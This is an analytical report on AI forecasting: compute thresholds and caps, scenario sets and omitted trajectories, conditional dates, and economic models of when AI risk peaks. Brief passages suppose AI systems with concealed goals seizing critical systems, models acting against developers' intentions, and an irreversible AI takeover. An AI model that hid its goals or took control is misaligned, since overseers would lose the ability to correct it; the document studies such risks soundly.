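Some laws also set thresholds for total compute. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and places extra duties on its developer, once the cumulative compute used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A developer can't avoid these duties by training slowly. The AI Diffusion Framework, a US export rule that the government has since abandoned, set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Developers may exceed either threshold if they meet the requirements.

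While the largest runs keep growing, a fixed threshold covers more and more models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. They also forecast that a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run to date would cover a fairly stable 14 to 16 new models a year. This rule would give a regulator who wants to supervise only the leading developers a predictable workload, but it would release older models from supervision even though they had become no less capable.

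Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects more than 200 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 in the middle of its three scenarios. The scenarios differ in how much developers invest and how many of them keep up with the leader.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
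| Notable new models in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models in 2030 with over a tenth of the largest run's compute | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

In the conservative scenario, companies finish the clusters already under construction and then stop increasing their investment. The number of models above the threshold still rises sixfold in three years. The count keeps rising even after the largest runs have almost stopped growing, because later models can match an earlier record without exceeding it. A regulator therefore can't take a rising count as evidence that the largest runs are still growing.

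Epoch AI used a limit on totals to correct its scenarios. Its first versions specified the largest run of each year, and Epoch AI then added up the power needed to train every model. The total for 2030 was implausibly high, so it cut the assumed cost of that year's largest cluster by about a third in the median scenario and by half in the aggressive one. Even then, training in the aggressive scenario would need about 700 GW, several times what most forecasts project for all AI uses. Epoch AI calls this plausible but unlikely. It assigns no probabilities to the scenarios. The 80 percent intervals around each curve cover uncertainty in chip prices, running times and the spread of compute across models, but not in the scenario's investment path.

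Even past models are hard to count. Epoch AI has identified 33 models that it believes exceeded 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it can't rule out. It rates only 9 of the 33 estimates as high-precision. Inflection's own statements implied that its model Inflection-2.5 used 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold. Epoch AI raised the estimate to 10^25 because the model outperformed its predecessor, which had used that much. When developers disclose too little, Epoch AI often infers compute from test scores, and those estimates are off by an average factor of 2.2.

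### When a cap stops the runs but not the chips

Some campaigners and researchers want governments to agree on a global cap on the compute used in a single training run. Other proposals would cap the risk, or fix the share of compute that developers must spend on safety. A cap on compute per run would put a known ceiling on projections of the largest legal run, but it would not limit the number of chips. According to Epoch AI, the five developers with the most compute owned less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Demand from everyone else, and from customers of existing models, could keep the stock of chips growing.

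Suppose a cap takes effect when the largest cluster would need 100 days to reach it. Suppose also that the record for the largest cluster keeps doubling every seven months, as it has since August 2024.

| Years since the cap began | Size of the largest cluster | Days needed to reach the cap | Size of a 100-day run without the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 30 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 11 | 9 | 11 |
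| 3 | 35 | 3 | 35 |

On a chart of the largest training run, the line would be flat for the three years of the cap. If governments then lifted the cap, the next run could be 35 times larger than the last one. Without the cap, developers would have reached that level in stages and could have studied several generations of models on the way. The cap delays growth by three years but may make the first increase afterwards much more abrupt.

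Enforcement becomes harder too. At the start, an inspector who needs a month to discover an illegal run would find it before it reached a third of the cap. Three years later, a new illegal run could pass the cap in three days and reach ten times the cap by the end of the month. Inspectors would have to respond faster every year, or governments would also have to limit cluster size.

The table probably overstates the jump, because some companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them for larger training runs, and old chips wear out or become too expensive to operate. How much the stock's growth would slow depends on the share of chip demand that comes from training, which outsiders can only estimate.

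Capability can also keep rising under a cap on compute, because algorithms improve. Epoch AI's central estimate is that they improve threefold a year. At that rate, a run at the cap in the third year would match a run 27 times as large at the start. Epoch AI cites estimates from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year, which would make the multiple anywhere from about 6 to about 150. Some of that progress depends on large experiments and would slow under a cap, but nobody knows by how much. To hold capability constant, governments would have to keep lowering the cap at a rate they can't measure well.

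### Where the measurements stop

All these projections start from estimates of past training runs, but such estimates have become scarce for the leading models. In May 2026, Epoch AI acknowledged in a note to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* that data on closed models are limited after early 2025. In November 2026, it still reported that training compute had grown fivefold a year since 2020. An undated Epoch AI overview lists xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

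Grok-3, five months older, had used an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. If the largest training run had kept growing fivefold a year from that level, it would have reached about 8 × 10^27 FLOP by November 2026. No estimate from Epoch AI confirms or rules this out. The ten latest titles in its *Our latest work*, up to 3 December 2026, include several on chips and data centres but none on the training compute of a 2026 model. Outsiders have published informal guesses, but these are based on the chips a developer probably had and an assumed running time, so they can't show whether developers used the chips that way.

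The usual substitute, inferring compute from test scores, also fails for reasoning models. Epoch AI doesn't use it for them because they use a lot of compute when they answer questions, as well as in training. By 2026, most leading models were reasoning models.

Outsiders know more about the chips. Epoch AI tracks data centres through satellite images and building permits, and since September 2026 its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has provided estimates of the total computing capacity available to five leading developers. These estimates give a rough idea of speed in the identity at the start, but they don't show how many of the chips are used for one training run or for how long.

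A developer with enough chips for a larger training run may also choose not to do one. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that earlier GPT models were each about 100 times larger than the last, and that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for its initial training to keep to that pattern. OpenAI broke the pattern after GPT-4.5, a very large model that many people found disappointing. In that case, growth in training compute slowed while still well below every limit Epoch AI had calculated for power, chips, data and latency.

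## Should trajectories with no known peak be shown or left out?

Publishers should always report how many trajectories have no known peak, and they should draw those trajectories when readers have to prepare for the worst cases. Suppose a model produces 100 possible futures for some measure of AI, and in 40 of them the measure is still rising when the chart ends in 2040. The publisher may have good reasons to leave those 40 lines off the chart, but can still print next to it that 40 percent of the futures have no peak before 2040.

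Several people help decide whether a trajectory with no known peak is shown, and not all of them realise it. Analysts choose which trajectories to include and where the chart stops. Experts supply probabilities or decline to. An editor picks one number for the headline, often a median. A government department then chooses which trajectories to plan for from those the others have left in.

### Four sets of trajectories

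*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), sorts the possible paths of AI into four classes, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. If progress stalls, the best systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025. If it accelerates, they match or surpass people at most or all cognitive tasks. Hobbs and colleagues reviewed the literature, extrapolated trends and interviewed nine specialists, mostly in computing and robotics. An OECD expert group then reviewed the scenarios. The paper lists evidence for and against each class and adds eight variants, such as one in which progress continues but AI remains bad at learning and remembering.

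Hobbs and colleagues call all four classes plausible but give no probabilities, because they consider the uncertainty too great. They also warn that the classes don't cover every possibility, such as AI advancing rapidly until 2027 and then stopping. But the paper contains a rough ranking, because the specialists' own expectations for 2030 matched slowing or continuing progress. All of them still thought a wide range of outcomes plausible, for some including superintelligence by 2030, while others doubted that AI would match people even within decades.

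The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international group of experts, gives the same range, from a plateau to rapid acceleration, and finds little agreement on which path is most likely. It isn't independent confirmation, because it takes its four scenarios from the OECD, members of its writing team advised Hobbs and colleagues, and its chair, Yoshua Bengio, was one of the nine interviewees.

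In 2023, with the help of more than 70 experts, the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) picked five major uncertainties, including AI capability, safety and geopolitics, and defined two extremes for each. This gave 32 possible scenarios. GO-Science discarded the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. Its *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) adds labour displacement as a sixth uncertainty and rewrites all five scenarios. Two now assume that AI progress slows, two that it continues and one that it takes off.

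GO-Science leaves the likelihood of its scenarios out of scope. It chose a diverse set, which suits its purpose of testing policies under different conditions, but the number of scenarios that show an outcome does not indicate how probable that outcome is. A reader who estimated probabilities by counting scenarios would give slower progress 40 percent and a take-off 20 percent, and would give each of the OECD's four classes 25 percent.

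The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI*, an outlook for European decision-makers last updated in August 2026, gives a 5 percent probability of a plateau over the next 36 months, 50 percent of continued pace and 45 percent of accelerated pace. It describes the percentages as the institute's own assessment and gives no ranges around them.

The institute treats its three paths as covering every possibility, although none matches the OECD's slowing class. If AI improved at half its recent pace, the institute would have to count that as either a plateau or continued pace, whichever it resembled more. The 5 percent for a plateau therefore depends partly on where the boundary between those two paths lies.

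The 45 percent also depends on what counts as acceleration. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20 percent among experts in AI forecasting and 8 percent among superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting skills. Those estimates are for a threefold speed-up, whereas the appliedAI Institute describes acceleration more loosely, as gains that compound rapidly.

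### Where the curves go after 2030

Hobbs and colleagues give a numerical curve for each of their classes. For software tasks, they start from METR's time horizon of 137 minutes and a doubling time of seven months. The last column of the table shows what each rule would imply if it held after 2030, though Hobbs and colleagues do not claim that it will.

| Class | Rule | Time horizon in mid-2030 | If the rule continued |
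|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | One more doubling, then none | 4 hours | Stays flat |
| Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | Rises forever, ever more slowly |
| Continues | One doubling every 7 months | 24 days | Rises forever, exponentially |
| Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | More than a month | Becomes infinite around 2031 |

The last entry follows from adding up the doubling times. If the first doubling takes 7 months, the second takes 6.3, the third 5.67 and so on. Infinitely many doublings then take

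7 + 6.3 + 5.67 + … = 7/(1 − 0.9) = 70 months

Applied from autumn 2025, the rule breaks down in 2031, a year after the chart ends. Hobbs and colleagues call the 10 percent reduction in doubling time relatively arbitrary. They calculate that their accelerated scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling took 30 percent less time than the last, and in 2034 if it took 3 percent less.

Only the stalling class has a ceiling, at about four hours, and AI systems seem to have passed it already. GO-Science cites a METR measurement of 12 hours for February 2026, the month the OECD published the paper, though that estimate is rough and comes from METR's newer tasks. AI progress could still stall, but the plateau would now probably be higher. A publisher who draws a plateau at a fixed height has to redraw it whenever a new measurement exceeds that height.

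Hobbs and colleagues also cap every curve on the chart at one month because they think time horizons no longer measure capability well beyond that point. Their month is 43,830 minutes, including nights and weekends, which is about 18 weeks of work at 40 hours a week. Anything longer appears as "more than one month", which is a censored value. For science questions, where time horizons have been doubling every two and a half months, even the slowing class reaches the cap by 2030, so its entry is the same as the one for accelerating progress.

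The publishers' outlooks for later years are much vaguer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some experts expect data, chips, capital and energy to become harder to obtain at the necessary scale after 2030, but researchers may find ways to use them more efficiently. GO-Science adds an outlook to 2040 to its scenarios. In the slowest, called Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028, but a new type of AI system could later produce a sudden breakthrough for which institutions may be unprepared. Even this slowdown is therefore not a known peak. The appliedAI Institute limits its outlook to 36 months and updates it as new evidence appears.

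### How trajectories drop out unnoticed

Setting an end date is the simplest way to leave out a trajectory. Most of these scenario sets stop at 2030, as Epoch AI's compute projection does, so a reader cannot tell whether the publisher considered a peak in 2060.

Extending a trajectory by even two years can greatly change the growth it shows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states in its summary that the largest training runs could grow 125-fold by 2030, but gives a figure of roughly 3,000-fold in its main text. At fivefold growth a year, the rate it reports for recent years, training runs would grow 125-fold in three years and roughly 3,000-fold in five. Anyone who quotes such a multiple therefore has to give both the first and the last year.

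A set of scenarios can also leave out slow trajectories. On GO-Science's capability scale, even the lowest score means AI substantially more capable than today's, so none of its scenarios can show a plateau. One of GO-Science's key findings is that "AI capabilities will continue to increase". The evidence may support this, but the scenarios cannot, because GO-Science built the increase into the scale.

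The Department of Health and Social Care then narrowed the set further. It wanted to know how the health system should use and govern advanced AI, so it assumed that such AI would exist. It kept the two scenarios with continued progress and the one with a take-off, and dropped both with a slowdown. This was a sensible way to study the pressures that advanced AI would create, but it didn't test whether the department's plans would still make sense if AI fell short of expectations.

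Reporting only the median has a similar effect. If the appliedAI Institute's three paths are ranked by speed, the median falls within continued pace, because the plateau and continued pace together account for 55 percent of the probability. A headline that named only continued pace would omit the 45 percent chance of something faster. If the institute moved six percentage points from continued to accelerated pace, the headline would switch to accelerated pace, even though the forecast had changed only a little.

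Publishers have a good reason to prefer medians to averages. If a single path goes to infinity in 2031, the average for 2032 is infinite, even if that path has a probability of only 1 percent. The median is unaffected because it does not depend on how high the highest paths go, so readers need a second number for the share of paths that rise above the top of the chart.

### Conditional dates

Exclusions are hardest to spot when a forecast is conditional on the event happening. In June 2026 results, for example, an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute gave an 80 percent chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any intellectual job as well as skilled people, will exist before 2100. The panel's median date of 2050 assumes that AGI does arrive before 2100.

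Anyone who reads 2050 as the date by which AGI is as likely as not has dropped the other 20 percent. To put it back, let q be the chance that the event happens before the cut-off. Let G(t) be the chance that it has happened by year t, given that it happens before the cut-off. The overall chance that it has happened by year t is then

F(t) = q × G(t)

For 2050 this gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, or 40 percent. The overall median is the year in which F(t) reaches 0.5, so G(t) has to reach 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. This is the 62.5th percentile of the conditional distribution, which must lie after 2050, though how long after depends on the rest of the distribution. For instance, if the 75th percentile were 2070 and the probability were spread evenly between 2050 and 2070, the overall median would be 2060.

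The next table keeps the conditional median at 2050 and changes only the chance that AGI arrives before 2100.

| Chance of AGI before 2100 | Chance of AGI by 2050 | Where the overall median lies in the conditional distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 50th percentile (2050) |
| 80% | 40% | 62.5th percentile |
| 60% | 30% | 83rd percentile |
| 50% | 25% | 100th percentile (2100) |
| 40% | 20% | No median before 2100 |

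All five forecasters would give 2050 as their conditional median, although the last one thinks AGI will probably not arrive this century. The fitted futures for the Spanish epidemic also had no overall median peak date, because only 26 percent of them had a peak.

The 40 percent for the panel is only approximate, because the median of a product generally differs from the product of the medians. Suppose three experts give chances of 95, 80 and 30 percent that AGI arrives before 2100. If it does, they give chances of 20, 50 and 90 percent that it arrives by 2050. The medians are 80 and 50 percent, which multiply to 40 percent. But multiplying each expert's two answers gives 19, 40 and 27 percent, with a median of 27. The institute could avoid the problem by multiplying each expert's answers before taking the median.

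Conditional forecasts can be very useful if they are always reported with their conditions. Sarma and colleagues want more of them, because decision-makers can't tell from a plain 20 percent chance whether anything they do would change it. They suggest asking how a trajectory would change under different investment or diplomatic choices. In the pilot study about a threefold speed-up, the estimate rose to 18 percent on the assumption that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. A government could watch for that condition and revise its plans if AI met it.

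### The case for leaving them out

A trajectory with no upper bound must eventually be wrong. The accelerating curve in the OECD paper would reach infinity in 2031, which no real quantity can do. Including such a trajectory can also make the others hard to read. On a linear axis that runs to 730 hours, a plateau at 4 hours and a slow rise to 48 hours both look close to zero.

These objections apply only to a particular way of drawing the trajectories. A logarithmic scale keeps the slow curves visible. The publisher can end the fast curve where the measure stops being meaningful and add an arrow to show that growth continues. The fact that growth has to end somewhere does not by itself justify drawing a low ceiling instead.

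The lack of a probability is a more serious objection. "Plausible" can mean a 5 percent chance or a 50 percent chance. If the publisher gives no number, readers will supply their own, perhaps by counting scenarios or picking the number they find most comfortable. The OECD calls a plateau plausible, and the appliedAI Institute gives it 5 percent. These claims are compatible, but a reader who gives the OECD's classes equal weight will consider a plateau five times as likely as the institute does.

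Sarma and colleagues reply that military planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Planners choose cases that are plausible, would have grave consequences and require preparation. Sarma and colleagues add that plans for difficult cases often work in easier ones too.

This answers the objection for cheap preparations but not for expensive ones. In the simplest case, a measure that is useful only under one trajectory is worth its cost if

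probability × damage avoided > cost

To be worthwhile, a plan has to avoid damage of at least 2.2 times its cost if the probability is 45 percent, and at least 20 times if it is 5 percent. An emergency plan that costs little and could prevent enormous damage meets both thresholds, so its supporters don't need to agree on the probability. A large building programme might meet only the first.

The appliedAI Institute's list of 33 recommended measures shows how probabilities can help. It marks 20 as worthwhile under any trajectory, 8 as useful unless AI plateaus, and 5 as useful only if progress accelerates. The last group includes plans for sudden job losses and emergency taxes. The group's 45 percent label is the chance that these measures will be needed, not how important they are. A government that worked through the list from most to least probable could leave the plans for the worst cases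 until last.

### What goes wrong without them

Removing the trajectories that don't peak also distorts the ones that remain. In the example of 100 futures, suppose 30 peak by the end of 2030, another 30 peak at a steady rate between 2031 and 2040, 20 more peak in the 2040s, and the last 20 peak after 2050 or never.

| | Chart ends in 2040 | Chart ends in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Futures that peak before the chart ends | 60 | 80 |
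| Median peak year among those futures | End of 2030 | 2034 |
| Median peak year among all 100 futures | 2037 | 2037 |

A publisher who drops the futures without a peak reports a median of 2030 in one edition and 2034 in the next, only because the chart covers more years. Readers might think new evidence had delayed the peak, but the median for all 100 futures is the same in both editions. Dropping the latest peaks can only make the typical peak look earlier.

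If high levels of the measured quantity are dangerous, leaving out trajectories with no known peak is also likely to leave out the worst futures. GO-Science's take-off scenario, for example, is the one in which AI systems with concealed goals gain control over critical systems. A planner who sees only trajectories that level off will prepare for a period of danger with a clear end.

Charting a trajectory also lets readers see when it is wrong and revise their views. For example, anyone could compare the OECD's four-hour plateau with METR's next measurements. Sarma and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on observations that should prompt such a revision. If AI completed on its own software projects that last several weeks, or automated more than half of AI research, planners would have to reconsider the slower trajectories.

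The share of futures without a peak is not a reliable probability, because it depends on the model and on the assumptions behind each run. But a median calculated from the same runs has the same weakness, so this is no reason to print the median and leave out the share.

### What happened in climate science

Climate scientists have already had a long dispute about a trajectory that many people mistook for the expected one. In the 2010s, most climate projections used four standard paths called Representative Concentration Pathways, or RCPs. Each is named for its approximate radiative forcing in 2100, the extra energy, in watts per square metre, that greenhouse gases and other human influences add to the climate system. In the lowest path, RCP2.6, the forcing peaks before 2100 and then declines, while in the highest, RCP8.5, it is still rising in 2100.

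RCP8.5 was a high-end scenario that combined rapid population growth with slow technological progress and heavy use of coal. Many studies nevertheless labelled it "business as usual", as if it showed what would happen without new climate policies. Hausfather and Peters objected to the label in *Nature* in 2020, arguing that such an expansion of coal had become increasingly implausible and that researchers should call RCP8.5 an unlikely worst case.

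The same year, Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy defended the path in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. They found that total emissions since 2005 had been within 1 percent of it, and thought it useful for planning up to mid-century. The two positions are largely compatible. A path can match 15 years of data and still be unlikely for 2100, for the same reason that early growth doesn't reveal a ceiling.

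The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) kept its high-emissions scenarios but changed how it described them. Its 2022 report on mitigation concluded that they had become considerably less likely but remained possible, and that RCP8.5 was useful for studying high risks but not as a picture of business as usual. For AI, this suggests that a publisher who worries that readers will misread a trajectory should first change its label, and remove it only if that fails.

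The same IPCC report also gives peak years for emission paths, though not all of them peak. Its summary table groups the paths by how much warming they lead to and gives, for each group, the median five-year period in which emissions peak, a range, and the percentage of paths that peak before 2100. If one end of the range falls among paths that peak later or never, the table shows three dots instead of a year. Paths without a peak therefore still count towards the median.

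This format would work for AI unchanged. For the 100 futures and a chart that ends in 2040, an entry could read "2037 (60 percent peak before 2040)", with three dots for the upper end of the range. The IPCC's percentages are shares of the paths that research teams chose to model, not probabilities, and anyone publishing AI trajectories would have to add the same warning.

### Formats for an open end

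Forecasters can also leave the range open. On Metaculus, a question about a date can allow answers beyond the last date on the scale. A forecaster might then put 70 percent of the probability on the years up to 2100 and 30 percent on "later or never", without spreading the 30 percent over particular years. If more than half of the probability lies after 2100, the median is "after 2100". An open range avoids the problem with conditional dates, but it doesn't separate an event in 2101 from one that never happens, so a publisher who cares about the difference has to ask a second question.

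Both formats describe when a trajectory peaks. A third describes how high it could go by giving a range of possible ceilings. Davidson and Houlden of the research organisation Forethought use this format in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). A software intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI software faster and faster without needing more chips. Davidson and Houlden treat the distance to the limits of software as one of several uncertain quantities and calculate how much progress would follow from different combinations of values.

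As a simpler example, suppose a capability measure doubles every seven months until it hits a ceiling and stops abruptly. Nobody knows the ceiling, but the forecaster thinks it lies between 10 and a million times the present level, with each tenfold step in that range equally likely.

| Years from now | Level if growth has not stopped | Chance that growth has stopped | Median level |
|---|---|---|---|
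| 2 | 11 | 1% | 11 |
| 4 | 116 | 21% | 116 |
| 6 | 1,250 | 42% | 1,250 |
| 8 | 13,400 | 63% | 3,160 |
| 10 | 145,000 | 83% | 3,160 |

The median follows the exponential for almost seven years and then stays flat at 3,160 times the present level. Half of the futures are still growing when the median flattens, and one in six is still growing after ten years. A chart with only the median line would look like a forecast that growth will stop in year seven, so it also has to show the share of futures still growing, given in the third column.

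The forecast depends heavily on the range of ceilings the forecaster considers possible, and early data provide little help in choosing that range. If the highest possible ceiling were a billion times the present level instead of a million, the chance that growth stops within eight years would be 39 percent instead of 63. The chance that it stops within four years would be 13 percent instead of 21, so a forecaster using either range would expect growth to continue at least that long.

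## When would the risk itself peak?

A growing quantity such as training compute must level off eventually because resources are finite, but no similar argument guarantees that the hazard rate will fall. The hazard rate falls only if something makes later months safer than earlier ones, so every model with a risk peak rests on an assumption about what that something is.

### Danger per month and danger per step

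Recent work on AI risk follows Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* in separating two kinds of danger. State hazard accumulates with time spent at a given level of capability, while step hazard accumulates with each unit of capability gained, however long the gain takes. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, attributes state hazard to the repeated opportunities a model in use has to act against its developers' intentions, and step hazard to the inherent danger of training a stronger model.

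Suppose AI passes through four levels of capability. The state hazard is 0.005 a month at the first level, 0.010 at the second, 0.015 at the third and 0.020 at the fourth. Moving beyond each level adds a step hazard of 0.04, spread evenly over the months spent at that level. AI spends three months at each level at full speed and six months at half speed.

| | Full speed (12 months) | Half speed (24 months) |
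|---|---|---|
| Total state hazard | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Total step hazard | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Cumulative hazard | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Probability of catastrophe | 27% | 37% |
| Highest hazard rate per month | 0.033 | 0.027 |

Slowing down doubles the total state hazard and leaves the total step hazard unchanged. The hazard rate is lower at every level of capability, but the combined total is higher because the danger lasts twice as long. Anyone who compared only the heights of the two hazard curves would pick the more dangerous one. In this example, slowing down reduces the total only if safety research during the extra months cuts the hazard by more than about a third.

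A pause can produce a false peak. If development stops at the second level, the step hazard disappears and the hazard rate drops from 0.023 to 0.010 a month. It rises to 0.028 once development resumes and AI reaches the third level. A chart made during the pause would show the rate climbing and then falling by more than half, although the most dangerous months were still to come.

### When risk depends only on technology

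The simplest model by Trammell and Aschenbrenner contains only state hazard, and it covers all technology, including AI. Each level of technology, A, has its own hazard rate h(A), and the world passes through every level once. The cumulative hazard is then

H = ∫ h(A)/v(A) dA

where v(A) is the speed at which technology advances at level A. Doubling the speed over some range halves the time spent there, and so halves the hazard from that range. Faster progress can therefore raise the risk per year, by bringing dangerous technologies forward, and still lower the total.

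The exception is a world in which the cumulative hazard is infinite, where catastrophe is eventually certain with or without a temporary speed-up. Permanent stagnation also makes catastrophe certain, because even a small constant hazard rate adds up without limit. At 0.1 percent a year, a stagnant world would have an even chance of lasting about 690 years.

This model gives no reason to expect risk to peak. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that the model alone supports faster progress only on the "blind hope" that a rising trend will reverse.

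It also assumes that everything relevant to safety speeds up together. They give a counterexample in which protective measures improve on a fixed timetable, whatever happens to technology:

hazard rate = A/(1 + t)²

If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative hazard is 2 and the chance of surviving forever is 14 percent. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the cumulative hazard is infinite and the chance of surviving forever is zero. The hazard rate falls from the first day in both cases, so a chart of the early years would show risk declining. AI would resemble this example if safety research advanced at its own pace while capability research accelerated.

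### Why a richer society might buy safety

The existential risk Kuznets curve goes back to a 2020 paper by Aschenbrenner. As people grow richer, another car or holiday adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying, so they shift resources to safety.

The later model by Trammell and Aschenbrenner makes this precise. A planner chooses what fraction x of potential consumption people actually enjoy, and gives up the rest for safety. The hazard rate is

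c · A^α · x^β

where c is a constant. The exponent α determines how much more dangerous technology becomes as it advances, and β how strongly sacrifices reduce the danger. While society is poor, the planner sacrifices nothing, so x is 1 and the hazard rate grows α times as fast as technology. Beyond a certain level of wealth the planner starts to lower x, and the hazard rate turns down.

Whether it falls far enough depends on another number, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When consumption doubles, the value of one more unit falls by a factor of 2^γ.

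| Value of γ | Hazard rate in the long run | Chance of surviving forever |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Falls exponentially | Above zero |
| Exactly 1 | Falls in proportion to 1/t | Zero |
| Below 1 | Settles at a constant level | Zero |

The planner spends on safety until giving up another 1 percent of consumption would lower welfare by as much as the extra safety would raise it. If γ is above 1, the welfare from that 1 percent shrinks towards zero as society grows richer, while the value of survival approaches a fixed amount, so the planner keeps adding safety until almost no hazard is left. If γ is below 1, the welfare from that 1 percent grows at the same rate as the value of survival, and the planner tolerates a constant hazard forever.

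The middle row shows that eventual catastrophe can be certain even if the hazard rate peaks and then declines forever. For instance, a hazard rate of 0.1/t a year, where t is the year, falls to 1 percent in year 10 and 0.1 percent in year 100. The chance of surviving from year 1 to year 1,000 is 50 percent, but it falls to 25 percent by year 1,000,000 and keeps shrinking towards zero.

### A peak date chosen for clarity

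Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate their model with a γ of 1.5, in line with economists' estimates, and technology growth of 2 percent a year. Year 75 of the simulation represents the present, when the hazard rate is about 0.1 percent a year. The rate begins to fall around year 100, or roughly 2049. They chose the constants partly to put the turn there so that the illustration would be clear, so the simulation is not evidence of when the risk will peak.

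The chance of surviving from the present onwards is about 65 percent, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.43. About 8 percent of that hazard comes before the peak. The hazard rate doubles every 35 years as it rises, but its decline eventually slows to 0.4 percent a year, at which rate it takes about 170 years to halve. Most of the risk comes during this long decline, and a report that gave only the date of the peak would leave that out.

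In the simulation, faster growth can also raise the yearly risk while lowering the total risk. If technology suddenly leaps ten years ahead, the hazard rate jumps from 0.10 to 0.12 percent a year, but the world skips ten years of danger, and its chance of survival rises by about 0.7 percentage points. A lasting speed-up helps further in this model, because the prospect of a richer future gives the planner more reason to protect it now.

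Some evidence suggests that rich societies spend more on safety. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, points to the rising share of research spending devoted to health, and to the sharp rise since 1970 in the cost of complying with US health, safety and environmental rules. But the evidence is correlational, and most of this money protects people from ordinary illness and accidents, so it doesn't show that a society will pay to prevent its own extinction.

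### When speed itself is dangerous

Step hazard weakens the case for speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call it transition risk and let it depend on the rate of progress raised to a power, ζ. If ζ is 1, the total step hazard is the same at any speed, as in the example with four levels. If ζ is above 1, doing several risky things at once is more dangerous than doing them in turn, and if ζ is below 1, it is less dangerous.

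With a ζ of 2, doubling the speed doubles the total step hazard. In the four-level example, the cumulative hazard would then be 0.38 at half speed, 0.31 at full speed and 0.40 at double speed. Full speed would be close to the safest choice, and going much slower or faster would increase the hazard.

In the December 2025 revision, Trammell and Aschenbrenner focus on which growth rate minimises total risk. They find that it is typically positive and "may easily be high". According to a passage from the revision quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog post, that rate can be finite if faster experimentation adds disproportionately to the danger. It remains above zero as long as there is any state hazard. To apply this result to AI, a government would need to know whether progress is already faster than the safest rate, which can't be determined from the theory alone.

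Safety policy can make faster progress less dangerous, but how much depends on the kind of safety measure. In the 2024 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, one measure protects against all the experiments under way at once, as monitoring wastewater for new viruses would. Protective equipment doesn't work this way, because every laboratory needs its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that their model overemphasises shared measures, and they don't claim to have studied transition risk thoroughly.

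### Models in which the fall never comes

Of the two hazard functions without a peak in *The Economics of p(doom)*, by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, the first is linear in the logarithm of consumption:

hazard rate = λ · ln C

Here C is consumption, measured so that the hazard is zero when C is 1, and λ sets the scale. If consumption grows at a steady rate g from C = 1, the hazard rate after t years is λgt and the cumulative hazard is λgt²/2. Doubling the time therefore quadruples the cumulative hazard. Growiec and Prettner think AI that could do all human work might raise economic growth to 20 or 30 percent a year. At 25 percent, the hazard rate would climb about 11 times as fast as at 2 percent.

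In the version with an upper bound, the hazard rate levels off instead but never returns to zero. Humanity cannot survive forever in either version. Faster growth can only make the catastrophe come sooner, which is the opposite of its effect on the Kuznets curve.

The disagreement isn't about what people should want. Growiec and Prettner also calculate that, under realistic assumptions, a benevolent planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction, and might even refuse to develop such AI if the risk could not be eliminated. This does not hold if welfare rises without limit as consumption grows, much as the Kuznets curve fails to bring lasting safety when γ is 1 or less.

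They doubt that anyone will act like that planner. Companies that keep slow human decision-makers risk losing to competitors that hand decisions to AI. Growiec and Prettner expect an AI takeover to be irreversible and consider current spending on safety far too low. In the Kuznets model, by contrast, the planner can always tighten safety policy. If people lost control of AI while the hazard was still rising, nobody would be able to bring it down, however rich the economy became.

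### Does the time of perils end?

Aschenbrenner calls the dangerous period around the peak a "time of perils", an idea that goes back to the astronomer Carl Sagan. The idea is that existential risk is unusually high now but will later fall to a very low level and stay there. The philosopher David Thorstad objects that people have mostly asserted the second part without a strong defence.

The value of reducing risk now depends heavily on when the risk peaks. If the chance of catastrophe is one in six per century forever, humanity can expect to survive five more centuries on average. Removing all risk from the present century would raise that to six, a gain of one century. If the risk is instead one in six this century but only one in 1,000 in each later one, the expected future is 833 centuries, and removing this century's risk adds another 167. This century's risk is the same in both cases,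 so the larger gain comes entirely from the lower risk afterward.

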